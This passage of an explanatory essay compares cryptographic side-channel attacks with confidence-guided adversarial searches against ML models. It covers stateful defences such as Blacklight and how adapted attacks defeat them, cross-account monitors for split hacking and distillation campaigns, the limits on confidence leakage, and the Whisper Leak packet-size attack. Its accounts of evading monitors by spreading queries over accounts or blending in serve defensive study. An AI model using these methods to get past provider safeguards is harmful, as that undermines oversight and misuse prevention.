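These results didn't last. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested four defences of this kind against attackers who adjusted to them. The table shows what happened to the success rate of one well-known attack against Blacklight:

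| Pictures | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Larger photographs | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |

For each of the other three defences, at least one attack also succeeded almost every time. The extra queries cost little. On small photographs, the attack needed about 900 queries without any defence, and Blacklight added about 640, which cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase in cost Feng's group found was about $18.

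Feng and colleagues argue that the defences themselves leak information, because a rejection depends on how the provider measures similarity, which the attacker isn't supposed to know. The provider could return a random answer instead, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might recognise it. An honest user who sent the same picture twice could also get a wrong label.

Raising Blacklight's threshold to make it stricter increased the share of ordinary pictures it rejected from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. A service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detecting attacks and accepting ordinary pictures,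 and derives upper limits on detection rates for a broad class of similarity measures.

The account bans of 2019 had also become less effective. The attacks now took only 67 to 1,063 queries, so 2 to 21 accounts were enough, depending on the attack. Part of this drop is due to an easier test, since two of the six attacks had access to scores, while the 2019 attacks had only labels.

Feng's group also ran a small test on text, which is closer to the film reviews that Formento and colleagues altered. Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym attack from 100% to 0%, and an adapted attack raised it to 78%. The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, so a reader might have noticed.

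### Requests that share a purpose

Similarity is harder to judge in requests to a language model, because two requests can serve the same purpose without sharing any words. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to detect people who split a forbidden hacking task among several accounts so that each part looks harmless.

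An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request looks. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any account. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one campaign. This last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

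In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of campaigns and an ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 75%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large, and a real provider has far more of it than they simulated.

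Six people with full knowledge of the monitor spent two months trying to get past it. It caught attacks that nobody had divided among accounts, because the testers kept sending variants of the same text in new sessions. It flagged a request more often when more related material had built up in other sessions. A search guided by stated confidence also sends many variants of one input, but the group didn't test such a search.

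### Groups of ordinary users

Khilar studied a harder case, in which the provider can't link accounts by payment or network data and has only the queries. The attackers spread their questions over 50 accounts and collected the answers in order to copy the model. Khilar's detectors were tested on 17 weeks of chat data not used to design them. They caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In an earlier test, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

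But those 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When attackers held 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reasonably free of false alarms. This is because ordinary users also act in groups. A class of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send the same template from ten accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than every such group that week.

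Detectors are especially likely to mistake harmless testing of a model for an attack. When Khilar simulated harmless users who asked the model a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying. Researchers who measure stated confidence, as Dai and Wang did, send similar traffic.

A campaign that differs only slightly from ordinary traffic can still give itself away if it goes on long enough. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the best possible test needs on average about

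$$\text{weeks} = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

where *D* measures how much the detector's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign (statisticians call it relative entropy). For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the top of the fraction is 4.6. If *D* is 1, the provider needs about five weeks, and if *D* is 0.1, about 46. The provider is now the one who accumulates noisy measurements, as the attacker did with power traces, and an attacker who blends in makes each of them less informative.

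Detecting a series of queries is useful against someone who needs months of answers to train a model. A search by comparisons may finish too soon to be detected, since 450 queries at five seconds each take less than 40 minutes.

### What one provider looks for

Providers normally know more about an account than its queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy its Claude models, which it attributes to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google had announced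 a few weeks earlier that it had disrupted similar attempts.

Closing accounts one by one achieved little, because new ones replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that by September the company was instead trying to trace whole networks of accounts to the organisation behind them. It also blocks requests that it confidently links to a campaign, and can make users it suspects prove their identity.

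Two campaigns in the September document show that a daily cap per account might achieve little. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is more than 800 per account, so a cap could at least have slowed it. In the other, Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so a cap low enough to stop it would also have stopped most ordinary users.

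Both documents concern copying, which takes hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges and involves many accounts that can be linked. Someone who needs 450 queries to alter one photograph can send them all from a single account, so there may be no other account to link it to.

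## Where the two kinds of leak agree and where they differ

In the attack on the door lock, the lock's delay depended on the code, and the attacker chose what to type, combined many measurements, and tested each possible digit against them. A search guided by a model's stated confidence also uses an informative output and chosen inputs, but it combines measurements differently and can't test guesses the same way.

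### The four steps applied to stated confidence

A model's stated confidence depends on a hidden estimate that Kumaran and colleagues found inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B after it has read a question and its answer options but before it commits to one. This activity explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. Each measure reflected parts of the activity that the other missed, which suggests that both are lossy readings of a richer signal. A power trace is lossy too, since the current shows roughly how many bits changed but not which ones. But a key is itself worth stealing, whereas an attacker wants a model's certainty about a film review only because it shows whether her last change helped.

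Choosing the inputs matters more in a search guided by a model's stated confidence than in many attacks on chips. Kocher's attacker could eavesdrop on other people's ciphertexts, because any set of known inputs carried information about the key. But overhearing other people's conversations with a chatbot tells an attacker almost nothing about which words to change in their own text.

An attacker can combine power traces because they all depend on the same key, so a thousand encryptions of random messages all provide evidence about one key byte. Formento and colleagues combined up to 20 rated guesses into a score, but each score applied to only one version of one text. At a temperature near zero, asking the model again about the same version should give the same reply, so averaging repeated replies would not help.

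The two kinds of attack differ most in how the attacker tests guesses. With power traces, an attacker can check every guess at a key byte against measurements she already has, so extra guesses take computing time but no further contact with the chip. Nobody can calculate in advance how confident a model will be about a reworded sentence, so each new wording takes at least one more query. This helps the provider, because every guess leaves a record on its servers. Brumley and Boneh's attack on a web server was closer to a confidence-guided attack in this respect, because they had to send new numbers for each bit of the key.

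### Is stated confidence a side channel?

In cryptography, a side-channel attack typically exploits an algorithm's implementation rather than its design. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out that the leak can be physical or can come from an auxiliary function such as error messages, which Bleichenbacher used in 1998 to decrypt messages. Stated confidence looks rather like an error message, because software returns it as text for a good reason and an attacker can read it without physical measuring equipment.

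*Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) also counts "information published on purpose" as a side channel. The survey covers attacks on smartphones, where apps could read how much memory another app was using or how much data it had sent. These figures seemed harmless and many legitimate apps relied on them, but attackers could use them to work out which websites the phone's owner had visited. By this standard, Intel's energy meter is a side channel, and stated confidence could be one too.

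The same survey gives a reason not to count stated confidence as a side channel. It excludes anything an attacker reads directly from the main channel. For example, phones looking for familiar Wi-Fi networks may broadcast the networks' names unencrypted, and someone who collects those names is reading them directly. A language model states its confidence in its text, which is its main channel.

Debenedetti and colleagues' definition also excludes stated confidence, because it covers only cases where the components around a machine learning model leak significantly more about its training data or its users' queries than the model would by itself. One of their examples is a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data. Any passage the system does produce was not on the filter's list. They added 1,000 private keys to such a list, without training the model on them, and recovered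 about 90% of the keys one token at a time, using around 340,000 queries per key. This attack resembles the attacks on RSA much more than a search guided by confidence does, because the secret was fixed and the attack recovered it in pieces.

Some defences against guided searches are themselves side channels by this definition. Blacklight rejects a picture that closely resembles one from any other account, so a customer can upload a picture and learn from a rejection that somebody else has already sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with 1,000 pictures the system had received and 1,000 it hadn't, and classified all 2,000 correctly. A detector that keeps a separate record for each account doesn't have this leak, but an attacker can then divide her queries among several accounts.

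Whether stated confidence is a side channel depends partly on which information is meant. A user who asks how sure the model is gets the answer directly, as the provider intended. An attacker who alters a text word by word can also infer from the replies how that confidence changes, which nobody intended to publish. But even that isn't secret in the way a key is, so "optimisation signal" seems a better term than "side channel".

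### A key stays the same, but a useful direction doesn't

The direction that helps an attacker's search, unlike a cryptographic key, changes with the text, the goal and the model. For example, a synonym that lowers the model's confidence in one film review may raise it in another.

Some results, however, carry over to other questions or models. Obadinma and Zhu found fixed strings that lowered confidence on many different questions, and Zhang and colleagues fooled one model with photographs altered using another. These results are more like a stolen key, because the attacker can reuse them without repeating the work.

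A fixed secret puts a chip's owner at risk, but it also gives the designer something definite to protect. Backes and Köpf (2008) observe that computing power seldom limits a side-channel attacker, so security often depends on how much secret information her measurements reveal. Re-keying and masking limit that information on a chip, but a search guided by a model's stated confidence has no key to replace and no single value to split into shares. The provider would have to limit the queries in each search, but it doesn't know where one search ends and another begins.

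### An output that people need to be informative

Masking can make a chip's current independent of its key, and the cardholder loses only some speed, because nobody needs the current to depend on the key. Stated confidence, however, is useful only if it depends on the model's certainty. Otherwise it couldn't serve any of the three common uses that Dai and Wang list: deciding when a model should decline to answer, making it correct answers it is unsure of, and telling people how far to trust a reply.

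An honest user mostly compares a model's stated confidence across different questions, where it may differ by tens of points, while an attacker compares it across near-copies of one input. Reporting confidence on a coarse scale can therefore hide the small differences an attacker needs and keep the large ones that help users. Intel's filtered energy readings are similar in that they are useful over a second but poor over a millisecond.

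But an attacker may be able to get the same information in another form. Zhang and colleagues switched to comparisons when ratings proved too coarse, and an attacker can also combine several guesses or count how often repeated answers agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that small models' stated confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but that the spread of their token probabilities did this substantially better. This is another reason not to rely on an uninformative number for protection.

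Masking acts earlier than any of these defences. It randomises the values the chip handles, so if the design is sound, an attacker gains nothing by measuring the chip's radio emissions instead of its current. Rounding a stated number changes one report of the model's certainty but not the certainty itself. The provider can't simply randomise the certainty too, because the model needs it to answer questions from honest users about its confidence.

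### Part of a key, or one altered text

Köpf and Basin's *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* names two conditions for a successful attack. The attacker must extract information about the key and then be able to recover the key from it. An attacker who knows 40 bits of a 128-bit key still has 2⁸⁸ keys to try, which would take almost ten billion years at a billion keys a second. If she knows 88 bits, the remaining search takes about 18 minutes.

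Partial information about a key can still be useful below that point, because a leak can make some keys more likely than others without revealing any bit for certain. *Improving recent side-channel attacks against the DES key schedule* describes a method that ranks the possible keys by how well they fit the measurements and then tries them in order. Even so, a countermeasure that reduces the leak somewhat can make a practical attack infeasible.

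A search succeeds if it finds any input that works, and there may be many. Suppose the editor in the leaflet example can choose among four wordings in each of five places, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of her sentence. If 64 of them pass as plain, one version in 16 will do. She could find one with four ideal yes-or-no questions, since each halves the possibilities and 2⁴ = 16. A 128-bit key has only one correct value, so finding it takes at least 128 such questions. Real questions are rarely ideal, but the editor still needs much less information than someone trying to recover the key.

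Lowering an attack's success rate may also protect less than it seems to. If a defence reduces the rate to 10% and the attacker doesn't care which text she alters, 20 independent attempts give her an 88% chance of at least one success. The defence protects much better against an attacker who has to alter one particular text.

### How many bits an answer can carry

Information theory gives a limit on what any single answer can reveal. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) includes a proof that a system with *K* distinguishable outcomes can leak at most log₂ *K* bits. Applied to stated confidence, this gives:

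| Form of answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A number from 0 to 20 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| One of five words | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A comparison of two inputs | 2 | 1 bit |
| Twenty ratings, each one of five words | 5²⁰ | 46.4 bits |

The last row shows why a coarse scale gives little protection if one reply can contain many ratings.

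A confidence rating usually carries much less information than its scale allows, partly because models favour a few values. If a model gives 95 half the time, and 90 and 100 a quarter of the time each, its ratings carry 1.5 bits on average. This is why Dai and Wang measured less than two bits per rating on a scale that could carry 6.7.

Even those bits may have little to do with what somebody wants to know. The model used earlier to explain calibration stated 95% confidence on 60 questions and got 48 right, and stated 70% on the other 40 and got 26 right. Here are the amounts of information per answer:

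| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for a scale from 0 to 100 | 6.66 |
| Variety in the values the model stated | 0.97 |
| Information about whether the answer was right | 0.02 |

With 74 right answers out of 100, the uncertainty about whether any one answer is right is 0.83 bits. Knowing the stated confidence reduces this to 0.81 bits on average. The difference, called mutual information, is the 0.02 bits in the last row. It cannot exceed one bit here because, as *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) notes, a secret with two possible values can leak at most one bit.

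A comparison of two near-copies can tell an attacker more than a rating, despite its lower ceiling. Suppose half of all changes help, and the model picks the better version with probability *r* whether or not the change helped. Each comparison then carries

$$I = 1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

bits. This is 1 if the model is always right, 0.12 if it is right 70% of the time, and 0.007 if it is right 55% of the time. Real errors are less even. When Zhang and colleagues checked a large Qwen model's comparisons against its internal scores, it wrongly accepted a change only when the two versions were nearly level. It rejected helpful changes more often, which only slowed the search.

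Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the leak per answer to the number of queries. If a secret has *K* equally likely values and each answer reveals *I* bits about it, then finding it with an error rate of at most ε takes at least

$$N = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

queries. For a 128-bit key, an error rate of 1% and a leak of 0.01 bits per trace, that is about 12,600 traces. Halving the leak doubles the number. The paper's simpler formula, log₂(1/ε)/*I*, can't be exactly right for a yes-or-no secret. It would require seven one-bit answers for an error rate of 1%, although one fully reliable answer would settle the matter.

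Upper limits overstate the leak from chips as well. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) treats a masked chip as a communication channel and uses the channel's capacity as an upper limit on what the traces reveal about the key. An attacker can't choose the signals a chip gives off, as a radio engineer can to come close to a channel's capacity. According to *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020), mutual information can be smaller than a worst-case measure by an arbitrarily large factor. The paper leaves open whether the worst case is too pessimistic or the other measures underestimate the danger.

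The ceiling is the safer figure for a defender to use, but a low ceiling per answer doesn't guarantee a low total. Some searches took 450 queries, which could leak 450 bits if each returned a single comparison. Bucketing combined with blinding keeps the total low on a server, but in a search the attacker knows which answer belongs to which input, so the bits can add up.

### The size of encrypted packets

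Language-model services also have side channels in the strict sense. Most chatbots send their replies a few tokens at a time so users can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet, because the encrypted data is longer than the original by a constant amount. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record each packet's size and arrival time.

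In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that this series can reveal what a conversation is about. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. Each classifier's score was its precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of on-topic conversations that it flags). Guessing would score about 50%, while the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models.

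McDonald and Bar Or also considered an eavesdropper who watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that she could catch 20% of the on-topic conversations with no false alarms. But their figures imply that each test had only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so a single false alarm was enough to lower the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the attack, also warns that the amount and variety of the data limit these estimates.

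They tried three countermeasures, with these results for GPT-4o mini:

| Countermeasure | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini for this summary because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk, though the test only simulated the grouping. Some services that already grouped tokens were still vulnerable. The attack scored 99.1% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 83.5% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. Adding fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. When the classifier used only packet sizes, the fake packets lowered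 its score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Random padding leaves some information behind because the randomness largely averages out over many tokens. Suppose each token gets between 0 and 20 extra characters. This hides the length of a single token well, but an eavesdropper who knows the average padding can estimate the total length of a 400-token, 1,800-character reply to within about 120 characters. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that such cumulative sizes, along with the timing, explain why the attack still worked.

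By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and then Microsoft added a field of random text to each part of a reply, and Microsoft judged that this left no practical risk on its Azure service. That judgment can be right even with a score of 92.9%, because the topic was common in the test that produced the score. When almost every conversation is about something else, false alarms outnumber correct detections even if the false-alarm rate is low.

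Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* lists related attacks, including one that recovers confidential text from a service's data store at more than 25 tokens a second. Its proposed defences are again padding and sending tokens in groups.

The user's software discards the padding and the fake packets, so she reads the same reply as before, whereas noise added to a stated confidence changes the reply itself. A provider could go further and send packets of equal size at fixed intervals. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection, but it uses more bandwidth and delays the reply, so they preferred fake packets.
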